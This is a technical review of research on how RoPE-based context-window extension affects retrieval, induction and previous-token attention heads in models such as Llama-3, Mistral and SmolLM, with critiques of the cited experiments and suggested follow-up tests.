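The Preferred Networks models have all four features that Bertsch and colleagues found harmful. They normalise queries and keys separately in each head, share keys and values between heads, use sliding windows and train first on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The worst model in OlmPool combined the first three. The Preferred Networks models encode position differently from those in OlmPool, so one can't predict their scores from OlmPool, but they are probably not typical of models that extend easily. Heads in a design like Llama 3's could be either more stable or less stable than theirs.

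The number of heads is also small. If the 52 retrieval heads were independent trials, losing one would be compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 10 percent. Heads in the same model are not independent, so the real uncertainty is larger. The results are enough to rule out wholesale reassignment of retrieval in these models, but not to distinguish very rare losses from occasional ones. The evidence on new heads is weaker still. The 128-dimensional design gained nine and the other two designs gained five between them, but six of the nine came from one unusual run.

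Model size may directly affect turnover. A model with 24 to 96 full-attention heads has few that could take over another head's function, while Llama-2-7B has 1,024 heads. Larger models may contain more near-duplicate heads that can swap functions during training. Tokui and colleagues also trained one 3-billion-parameter model of each design, but they report retrieval heads in those models only after the extension.

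They didn't switch off any heads, so it isn't known whether retrieval depends on the 51 surviving heads as much as it did before. They also didn't score previous-token or induction heads. Many previous-token heads may be in the 18 sliding-window layers, where neither the rotation nor the range of distances changes, so one would expect those heads to be stable.

The clearest next experiment would be to repeat the nine extensions with ordinary RoPE and a higher base, using the same data and test. Researchers could then attribute any additional loss of retrieval heads to the changed position encoding.

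## Llama-3 and Mistral extended with synthetic data

Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2025), in *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, extended Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 many times with different data and compared the retrieval heads in the resulting models. The Preferred Networks and OlmPool experiments had instead varied the design of the models and kept the training data the same.

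Zhao and colleagues extended each model's context window from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. They raised the RoPE base from 500,000 to about 6.3 million in Llama-3 and from 10,000 to 59,300 in Mistral. In both models, the rotary pair that made exactly one turn in 8,192 tokens now turns at a quarter of its former speed. Pairs that were already slower slow down by more than that, so the longer window introduces no unfamiliar angles. Mistral's heads can attend only to recent text, a limit the researchers raised to 16,000 tokens. Information from further back can affect the answer only if heads in earlier layers carry it forward.

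They trained only the attention heads, because earlier research links the feed-forward blocks to memorised facts and attention to the use of information in the context. They used LoRA, a method that keeps each original matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $A$ reduces the hidden state to eight numbers and $B$ expands them again. The query matrix in a layer of Llama-3 serves 32 heads, so the corrections to all of their queries depend on the same eight numbers per token. Training was also short, with roughly 12 million tokens in one pass through the smaller training sets, compared with 8 billion in the Preferred Networks extensions. These limits make it hard to build a new head from nothing, so these extensions probably rely mainly on heads that could already do something useful.

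### Three tasks and their synthetic versions

In the first task, MDQA, the model gets many paragraphs and has to answer a question using the one that contains the answer. For example, it has to name Don Quixote's horse. One paragraph describes a sculpture of the horse without naming it, and another gives its name, Rocinante. In the second task, MuSiQue, the model has to combine three facts from different documents. The third task comes from the Summary of a Haystack (SummHay) benchmark. The model gets ten documents and a statement, and has to cite the two documents that support the statement, even though they may word the point quite differently.

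The researchers made synthetic versions of each task by varying how the relevant facts were expressed and what text surrounded them. For the question-answering tasks, they either kept the real names or replaced them with four-character codes. The surrounding text was either varied prose or padding that repeated sentences such as "The grass is green."

Another version had no natural language in the documents. For MuSiQue, the text is a list of dictionaries, and a typical question is "What is the TZAM of the UDPB of the ERQG of KVTJ?" The model has to look up ERQG in the dictionary KVTJ to get FQDR, then UDPB in FQDR to get BPUG, and then TZAM in BPUG to get the answer, XDPW. This takes the same three steps as a real question, but the model doesn't need to understand a sentence.

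The symbolic data for MDQA, a simpler single-step lookup, came from Xiong, Papageorgiou and colleagues (2025). Their paper, *From Artificial Needles to Real Haystacks*, found that training on it improved retrieval in GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, it was a poor substitute for real data. Llama-3 had an F1 score of 0.48 on real MDQA questions after training on symbolic data and 0.82 after training on real data. More realistic synthetic data didn't reliably help either. Paragraphs with real names and varied prose gave only 0.37. On SummHay, though, the best synthetic data gave 0.79, close to the 0.81 from real data.

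### The number of heads that take part

Zhao and colleagues counted every head with a retrieval score above zero. The table shows the results for Llama-3 on MuSiQue, with F1 scores measured on real questions. The overlap is derived from the percentages in their appendix.

| Training data | Heads with a positive score | Also positive after training on real data | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions | 129 | 129 | 0.45 |
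| Real names, repeated padding | 112 | 85 | 0.41 |
| Real names, varied prose | 94 | 76 | 0.37 |
| Codes for names, repeated padding | 74 | 61 | 0.34 |
| Symbolic dictionaries | 100 | 87 | 0.32 |
| Codes for names, varied prose | 67 | 58 | 0.29 |

Training on real data produced the most heads with positive scores and the best answers. Between 13 and 24 percent of the heads that scored positive after training on synthetic data did not after training on real data, so the researchers' description of the synthetic-data heads as strict subsets of the real-data heads isn't quite right.

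Requiring only a positive score is much looser than the usual threshold of 0.1. Zhao and colleagues scored the heads on about 40 MuSiQue texts, and a head counts if it copied one answer token in one of them. By this standard 13 percent of Llama-3's heads qualify, compared with 3 to 6 percent in the models that Wu and colleagues tested at the stricter threshold. The count also depends on the number of texts, because each one gives every head another chance to score. On MDQA, even the heads that real and synthetic training had in common averaged only about 0.05.

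A more serious problem with the comparison is that the researchers scored each model on the kind of data it was trained on. They tested the dictionary-trained model on dictionaries and the question-trained model on real questions. A head that copies "Rocinante" but doesn't help copy "XDPW" would be missing from the symbolic count even if its weights and behaviour were identical in both models. Scoring all the models on the same real questions would separate the effect of training from the effect of the test.

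For MuSiQue, the score also counts only the tokens of the final answer. In the dictionary example, a head that finds "FQDR" or "BPUG" gets no credit, although the model needs both to reach "XDPW". Such heads can matter a great deal. When Gema and colleagues disabled the heads their own method selected in Qwen3-8B, the model's MuSiQue score fell from 0.55 to 0.08, while disabling random heads changed it by no more than 0.05.

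Zhao and colleagues tested whether the heads they found matter by switching off the ten highest-scoring ones. Performance on the real tasks dropped sharply. Switching off ten random heads usually lowered F1 by less than 0.05, except in Llama-3 on MDQA.

They then asked whether a model does better when its synthetic training recruits more of the heads that training on real data recruits. For Llama-3, the rank correlation between the share of these heads recruited and the F1 score on real data was 1.00 for SummHay and 0.75 for MuSiQue, but only 0.22 for MDQA. The symbolic dictionaries for MuSiQue were an exception, with the largest share of the real heads among the synthetic sets but the second-lowest F1. On MDQA, a model trained only on real "who" questions had 112 scoring heads and an F1 of 0.65, while one trained on codes in varied prose had 154 and an F1 of 0.49.

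In Mistral, by contrast, more scoring heads often accompanied worse performance, so a larger count doesn't mean that a model retrieves better. Real MuSiQue data gave 111 scoring heads and an F1 of 0.31, while synthetic data with real names and varied prose gave 178 heads and an F1 of 0.21. On SummHay, one synthetic set produced 497 scoring heads, nearly half of all the heads in the model, compared with 91 for real data. The researchers suggest that Mistral's limited attention range may spread retrieval over more heads.

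### Different heads for copying and for finding the source

For SummHay, Zhao and colleagues scored heads in two ways. The ordinary retrieval score is higher for heads that copy the document numbers in the answer, and the insight score is higher for heads that attend to the passages supporting the statement. The researchers treated the scores of all heads as one vector and compared vectors by their cosine, which is 1 if the scores are proportional.

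| Scores compared, all after training on real data | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| MDQA copying and MuSiQue copying | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| MDQA copying and SummHay copying | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| MDQA copying and SummHay passage finding | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| SummHay copying and SummHay passage finding | 0.08 | 0.07 |

If the scoring heads were chosen at random and had equal scores, the cosine for Llama-3 would be about 0.14 in the first row and 0.08 in the third. The two question-answering tasks therefore use largely the same heads, but the heads that find supporting passages are nearly unrelated to those that copy answers.

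The last row is the most informative because both scores come from the same model and task, so neither the training data nor the rotation can explain the difference. The passage-finding heads are also concentrated in the middle layers, while the copying heads are mostly in the last two thirds of the model. This is consistent with some heads finding the source and others copying from it, as Zhang and colleagues' query-focused heads also suggest.

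The 0.84 compares two models that started from the same weights and were then extended separately on different data. Since the numbering of heads is arbitrary, the two extensions would settle on the same heads only if the starting weights largely determined the choice. Zhao and colleagues similarly suggest that pretraining had primed these heads.

"Primed" can mean two things, however. The heads may already have retrieved facts in the original Llama-3, and extension kept them in that role. Or they may have done something else, and extension gave them a new role because training could easily adapt their queries and keys. The similarity between two extended models would be high in either case.

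### Patching heads from one extended model into another

Zhao and colleagues investigated why training on real and synthetic data gives such different results if both recruit many of the same heads. They used activation patching between models, a method from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024).

At every token of each test question's prompt, they replaced the outputs of selected heads in the model trained on synthetic data with those of the same heads in the model trained on real data.

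The researchers compared three groups of equal size: heads that scored in both models, heads that did not score in both, and random heads. They define the second group as heads that scored only after training on real data, but the reported group sizes match a count that also includes heads that scored only after training on synthetic data. For MDQA with symbolic training, 101 heads scored in both models, and the researchers patched 71 of them.

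The table gives F1 scores for that case and for several that went differently.

| Model and weights trained | Synthetic data | Before patching | Heads scoring in both models | Heads scoring in only one | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, attention only | MDQA, symbolic | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3, attention only | MDQA, real names and padding | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
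| Llama-3, attention only | MuSiQue, real names and varied prose | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Mistral, attention only | MDQA, codes and padding | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Mistral, attention only | MDQA, symbolic | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3, all modules | MDQA, symbolic | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3, all modules | MuSiQue, symbolic | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.35 |

In the first case, patching the common heads closed about three quarters of the gap to the model trained on real data. The symbolic training had recruited these heads, but their outputs were less useful. Zhao and colleagues conclude that recruiting the right heads is necessary but not sufficient. They think the difference probably comes from earlier parts of the model, which pass different hidden states to the same heads. That is plausible, but the training also changed the heads' own matrices, and patching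 a head's output can't separate the effects of the two.

The patch also doesn't show that the symbolic model's heads were attending to the wrong tokens. Once a head in the first model attends to "Rocinante", its output may already carry the name, so patching could copy the answer into the second model.

The researchers patched heads only while the model read the text and the question, whereas the retrieval score measures heads while the model writes the answer. The two stages overlap only at the last token of the prompt, from which the model predicts the first token of the answer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from what the same heads do during reading.

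### Cases where patching did not help

The improvement from 0.48 to 0.73 is the clearest result in favour of the common heads. Across all tasks and data sets, patching the common heads gave a higher F1 than patching random ones in 13 of 16 comparisons for Llama-3 and 14 of 17 for Mistral, with one tie in each model. This advantage is fairly consistent, but the effects of patching vary so much in size that any single comparison is weak evidence. Patching random heads, for example, raised F1 from 0.41 to 0.70 in one version of MDQA and lowered it from 0.37 to 0.26 in another.

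Some failures are easy to explain. On SummHay, the best synthetic data already gave a score of 0.79, so there was almost nothing to gain, and patching the common heads lowered the score to 0.74. The failure on MuSiQue with realistic text is harder to explain, because the model trained on real data outperformed the patched model on the same questions. Replacing some heads can evidently disrupt others that depend on them.

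The symbolic case in Mistral seems to reflect a general incompatibility between the two models. Random heads did as much harm as the common ones, so we can learn little about retrieval heads in particular from this result. Symbolic training may have changed how the model encodes information so much that it couldn't use the other model's outputs.

A similar problem may explain the results in the last two rows. For these, Zhao and colleagues repeated the Llama-3 experiments with LoRA corrections in all modules, including the feed-forward blocks. Patching the common heads now beat patching random heads in only 8 of 16 comparisons, as expected by chance. On symbolic MDQA, patching the common heads lowered F1 from 0.46 to 0.33, whereas it had raised F1 after attention-only training. The average retrieval scores and the models' performance on the question-answering tasks were much as before.

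With attention-only training, both models keep the original feed-forward blocks, which still process a head's output in the same way. When training also changes those blocks, a head's output from one model may affect the other's later layers slightly differently, so patching can fail even if the heads do the same job. But the common heads may also have mattered less in these models, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Developers often train all the weights when they extend a model, so the attention-only result may not apply to those extensions.

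### Strengthened or repurposed

Prakash and colleagues used patching to compare a model before and after further training, a comparison that is missing here. They studied entity tracking, the task of keeping track of which object is in which place, in Llama-7B and two models fine-tuned from it. Replacing the outputs of only the group of heads that fetch the answer in the original model raised its performance to that of the fine-tuned models. They conclude that the fine-tuned models used the same mechanism as the original, with some additional components. All the models had the same context window, so the result doesn't show what happens when the rotation changes as well.

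*VERA* (2026) addresses the same question for heads that find relevant evidence in images. Its researchers fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model that processes images and text. On one set of questions, the average score of the top 5 percent of heads rose by about 25 percent. Existing heads may have become stronger. But if the researchers chose the top 5 percent again after training, new heads that displaced weaker ones would also raise the average.

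Zhao and colleagues' appendices contain no head scores for either model before its context was extended. We can therefore use the counts of 129, 112 and 74 heads to compare extensions of Llama-3 with each other, but not to tell how many heads changed their role. For example, the symbolic data would have reduced the number of scoring heads if the original model had 140, but increased it if the original had 50.

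A researcher could fill this gap fairly easily. The original MDQA texts are about 4,000 tokens long and fit in the unextended window, so the researcher could test the original Llama-3 and all its extended versions on the same real questions, then patch the original model's heads into each extended version at that length. It would be best to start with the attention-only versions, because their feed-forward blocks are identical to the original's.

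## Scaling methods that treat heads differently

Position interpolation, NTK-aware scaling and YaRN apply the same slowdown to every head in a model. If this suits some roles and harms others, a model should do better when each head has its own scaling. Several research groups have tried this, but most of their experiments measure how well the model performs rather than what its heads do, so they test for harm only indirectly.

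### An early method for facts in the middle of a text

*Found in the Middle* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents Ms-PoE, a method meant to stop models overlooking facts in the middle of a text rather than to extend their context window. It needs no training and divides positions by a ratio between 1.2 and 1.8 that differs from head to head. To choose the ratios, it counts the tokens in each head that get at least three times the average attention from the last token of the prompt. The heads with the most such tokens get ratios near 1.2, so that their behaviour changes least.

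The Ms-PoE paper calls these heads "position-aware", but they are content-matching heads, because they find the relevant passage wherever it is. A previous-token head puts almost all its attention on one token, so it would probably get a ratio near 1.8. That would move the peak of the toy previous-token head from distance 1 to 1.8. Ms-PoE therefore seems to protect content matching while weakening the heads that position interpolation should harm most.

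On questions about ten documents, the accuracy of Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on Llama, was 62.1 percent with the original positions, 63.1 percent with a ratio of 1.5 for every head and 65.3 percent with Ms-PoE. Assigning the Ms-PoE ratios to heads at random gave 61.7 percent, which suggests that it matters which head gets which ratio. But assigning them in order of head number gave 57.8 percent. Both of these assignments ignore what the heads do, yet their accuracies differ by 3.9 points, more than the 3.6 points between Ms-PoE and the random assignment. It would therefore take many random assignments to show that the gain comes from matching ratios to heads.

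*Mixture of In-Context Experts Enhance LLMs' Long Context Awareness* (2024) trains a small router in each head to choose among several rotations for every token, because the distance to the relevant information changes as the model generates text.

### Learning the settings for each head

*AdaRoPE* replaces hand-made rules with training. Each head $h$ gets its own speed for each rotary pair, and its own sharpening factor, which multiplies its scores in a text of $L$ tokens:

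$$\theta_{h,j} = e^{\xi_{h,j}}, \qquad \lambda_h(L) = \frac{(\ln(1 + r))^{\gamma_h}}{\tau_h}, \qquad r = \max(1,\, L/L_0)$$

Training adjusts $\xi$, $\tau$ and $\gamma$, while $L_0$ is the original window. The factor is constant on texts that fit in that window. On longer texts, $\gamma$ determines how fast the sharpening grows.

Heads get separate sharpening factors because no single factor suits them all. When the window grows from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, a retrieval head whose target outscores the other tokens by 10 needs its scores multiplied by about 1.21, which takes a $\gamma$ of about 0.16. A head that averages over the whole text needs a $\gamma$ near zero.

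The paper measures how widely a head spreads its attention by its effective length, $1/\sum_i \alpha_i^2$, which is 1 if all the attention is on one token and $L$ if all $L$ tokens get the same amount. In Llama-3-8B, one head in the first layer has an effective length of a few hundred tokens, which grows as the text gets longer. Another head, near the end of the model, has an effective length of 1 or 2 regardless of the text's length.

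In Llama-3-8B, groups of four heads share the same keys and must also share rotation speeds, although each head has its own sharpening factor. If a previous-token head and a retrieval head are in the same group, this method can't give them different rotation speeds.

### Extending two models from 8K to 64K

The researchers extended the context windows of Llama-3-8B and the small open model SmolLM-2-1.7B from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens. They started from YaRN's settings, froze all the model's weights and trained only the per-head settings on 100 samples from PG19, a collection of old books. Five passes through the samples in batches of eight take only about 60 training steps.

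They also tried further training with LoRA corrections to the query and key matrices, using 600 million tokens from PG19. In the two-stage version, they learned the per-head settings first, then trained them together with the LoRA corrections. The table gives RULER scores for Llama-3-8B.

| Version | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 82.37 | – | – | – |
| YaRN, no training | 75.76 | 71.10 | 66.84 | 12.80 |
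| AdaRoPE, weights frozen | 82.07 | 77.86 | 70.55 | 51.87 |
| YaRN, then LoRA | 83.34 | 80.23 | 73.84 | 61.60 |
| AdaRoPE and LoRA together from the start | 81.53 | 82.32 | 75.49 | 61.62 |
| AdaRoPE, then LoRA alone | 83.58 | 80.40 | 72.91 | 63.27 |
| AdaRoPE, then both together | 84.03 | 82.91 | 76.03 | 69.09 |

With frozen weights, the per-head settings raised the score at 64,000 tokens from 12.80 to 51.87 and removed almost all of YaRN's loss at 8,000. But the comparison is uneven because the AdaRoPE model had trained on long texts and the YaRN model had not. A single set of frequencies for all heads might also have improved with training.

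The researchers tested this in SmolLM-2-1.7B. The next table gives averages of the RULER scores they report at the four lengths.

| Version | Weights frozen | With LoRA training |
|---|---|---|
| YaRN | 17.3 | 29.3 |
| One learned set of frequencies for all heads | 17.5 | 33.0 |
| YaRN's frequencies, learned sharpening for each head | 19.2 | 31.6 |
| Learned frequencies for each head, uniform sharpening | 15.7 | 33.3 |
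| Full AdaRoPE | 22.6 | 37.6 |

With frozen weights, learning one set of frequencies for all heads gained almost nothing over YaRN, so the advantage of full AdaRoPE doesn't come only from training on long texts. This is the best evidence in the paper that uniform scaling fits existing weights poorly. But the frozen versions all perform poorly. At 8,000 tokens, full AdaRoPE scored only 30.07, while the original model scored 48.50.

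Sharing one set of frequencies also removes differences between layers, so the gain could come from treating early and late layers differently rather than from treating heads within a layer differently. Testing a version with one learned set per layer would help distinguish the two explanations.

In Llama-3-8B, the advantage of per-head settings shrinks once the weights can adapt. LoRA training raised the YaRN version's score at 64,000 tokens from 12.80 to 61.60. Training the per-head settings and LoRA together from the start gave almost the same score, 61.62. The two-stage version reached 69.09, but keeping the learned settings fixed in the second stage reduced this to 63.27. In this model, training can evidently repair or work around most of whatever harm uniform scaling does to particular heads, and the rest of the gain depends on the order of training. But in SmolLM-2-1.7B, full AdaRoPE's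 average lead over YaRN grew from about 5 points with frozen weights to about 8 with LoRA training. The paper reports only one result for each version, so small differences may be due to chance.

### The learned frequencies and known roles

*AdaRoPE* compares the learned frequencies with YaRN's by layer. The frequencies shifted lower in the early layers and higher in the deeper layers, mostly in the slowly rotating pairs. YaRN had already slowed these pairs, so the early layers slowed them further and the deeper layers partly reversed the slowdown. In models trained from scratch, the deeper layers instead ended up with slower rotation overall. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the first is a change from YaRN's settings in a trained model and the second is about absolute speeds.

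Papers disagree about which heads YaRN harms. *AdaRoPE* argues that uniform scaling makes previous-token heads drift towards tokens further back. This drift follows from the algebra of position interpolation, but YaRN's usual settings leave the 19 fastest pairs in Llama-3-8B unchanged. Training the frequencies mostly changed those of the slow pairs, which fits better with Gelberg and colleagues' view that scaling mainly disrupts content-matching heads.

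Retrieval heads are mostly in later layers, but the comparison by layer doesn't separate them from the other heads there, so it can't show that they need less slowing than YaRN gives them.

The researchers matched the settings to a known role only in SmolLM2-135M, a much smaller model. They found its strongest retrieval head by using Wu and colleagues' score on texts of up to 10,000 tokens. They then reset the learned frequencies of one head at a time to their starting values and measured how much worse the model predicted long texts. Resetting most heads made almost no difference, and resetting the strongest retrieval head made the most. Training had changed some of that head's medium and fast pairs more than others, rather than rescaling its frequencies uniformly.

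This shows that the frequencies of at least one retrieval head matter, but not that retrieval heads in general need a particular adjustment. Even the top head accounted for only a modest part of the gap between AdaRoPE and YaRN, so the gain must come from changes in many heads whose roles are unknown. The test also measured prediction loss, not whether the head attended to the right token.

For the same small model, the paper plots every head's effective length before and after scaling. With AdaRoPE, heads that attended narrowly stayed narrow, while those that attended broadly spread their attention further. How YaRN affects short-range heads is unclear from the plot, because the text and caption disagree on whether it distorts them with or without its sharpening. Effective length is also a limited test of whether a head has kept its role, since a previous-token head that started attending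 two tokens back would have the same effective length as before.

### Different frequencies assigned without regard to role

A model can also benefit from per-head frequencies that are unrelated to what its heads do. In *Breaking the Stage Barrier*, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2024) extended Llama-2-7B's context window from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, giving each of the 32 heads in a layer its own RoPE base, ranging from 1 million to 4.54 million. They assigned the bases by head number, which is arbitrary, and trained the model on 6 billion tokens.

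The model averaged 86.82 on hidden-fact tests, compared with 79.49 for a model with a uniform base of 5 million and 81.36 for one whose developers raised the base in three stages. In another experiment, Lian and colleagues spaced the bases evenly and assigned them to the heads in ascending order, which scored 84.30, and then in descending order, which scored 85.30. Reversing which heads got slow rotation therefore made little difference.

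Varying the base across heads may itself help, perhaps because training lets heads specialise according to the frequencies they are given. But every head in the mixed model also had a lower base than the heads in the uniform model. The experiment has no uniform model with the mixed model's average base, about 3 million, so it can't separate the two explanations. The result also doesn't rule out a benefit from matching frequencies to roles, since both orders ignored the roles equally. It does mean that better performance after training isn't evidence that the frequencies matched the heads' earlier roles.

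### YaRN for selected heads only

Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, proposes choosing which heads to rescale from their weights, without running the model on any text. For a head with query and key matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$, let $R(\Delta)$ be the rotation for distance $\Delta$. The measure is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{\Delta \in D} \frac{\lVert G(\Delta) - G(0)\rVert^2}{\lVert G(0)\rVert^2}, \qquad G(\Delta) = W_Q^\top R(\Delta)\, W_K$$

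where $D$ contains the distances 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on up to the context length. The matrix $G(\Delta)$ determines the score for any two hidden states, so $\rho$ measures how much rotation can change a head's scores. If $\rho$ is zero, distance has no effect on them at any of the distances in $D$. If it is high, the head can respond to distance, but it may not do so on real texts.

Bento compared $\rho$ with the heads' induction scores on repeated random tokens in four models. The rank correlations were between −0.55 and −0.74, so induction heads tend to have low $\rho$, as expected of heads that match content through slow pairs. But many other heads also have low $\rho$. In Mistral-7B, the ten strongest induction heads were among the roughly 300 heads (30 percent) with the lowest $\rho$.

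Bento then applied YaRN with an extension factor of 4 only to the half of Mistral-7B's heads with the highest $\rho$. The other half, which includes the strongest induction heads, kept their original rotation. The table gives perplexity.

| Version of Mistral-7B | 512 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Unscaled | 7.63 | 5.44 |
| YaRN on all heads | 19.37 | 162.96 |
| YaRN on selected heads | 12.92 | 130.34 |

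Selective scaling did less damage than scaling every head, but it also changed only half as many heads. Measured by average prediction loss (the logarithm of perplexity), rescaling the selected half caused 57 percent of the damage of rescaling all heads at 512 tokens and 93 percent at 4,096. Rescaling a random half might have done no more damage, but there was no control to test this.

Both texts also fit within the model's original window, where unscaled heads encounter no unfamiliar angles. This test can therefore show the benefits of leaving a head unscaled but not the harm. On a text four times longer than the window, the unscaled heads would be the ones at risk from unfamiliar angles.

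Both YaRN versions performed so badly at 4,096 tokens that their ranking means little. Bento attributes the high values to testing near the context limit, but the unscaled model did better at that length than at 512 tokens. Untrained YaRN usually does less damage. In the *AdaRoPE* experiments, Llama-3-8B with YaRN still scored 75.76 on RULER at 8,000 tokens, so the problem may be specific to Bento's implementation. Bento also did no further training, so the test can't show whether the selection would still matter after an ordinary extension. He calls the test a preliminary proof of concept.

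### From better performance to roles

The frozen-weight version of AdaRoPE links scaling to heads' roles most clearly, because it leaves each head's query and key matrices unchanged. If performance improves, the heads must be attending differently. They may have returned to what they did at the original length or started doing something else that helps predict the next word of a long book, because the training objective rewards both equally.

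A direct test would score the previous-token, induction and retrieval heads of SmolLM-2-1.7B in the original model, with YaRN, and with the learned settings that give each head its own frequencies, using texts that fit the original window. If a head's score drops under YaRN and recovers with the learned settings, scaling all heads the same way had disrupted its role. Swapping the learned settings between heads in the same layer would then show whether a head's role determines which settings it needs. If it does, swaps between two retrieval heads should do little harm compared with swaps between a retrieval head and a previous-token head.
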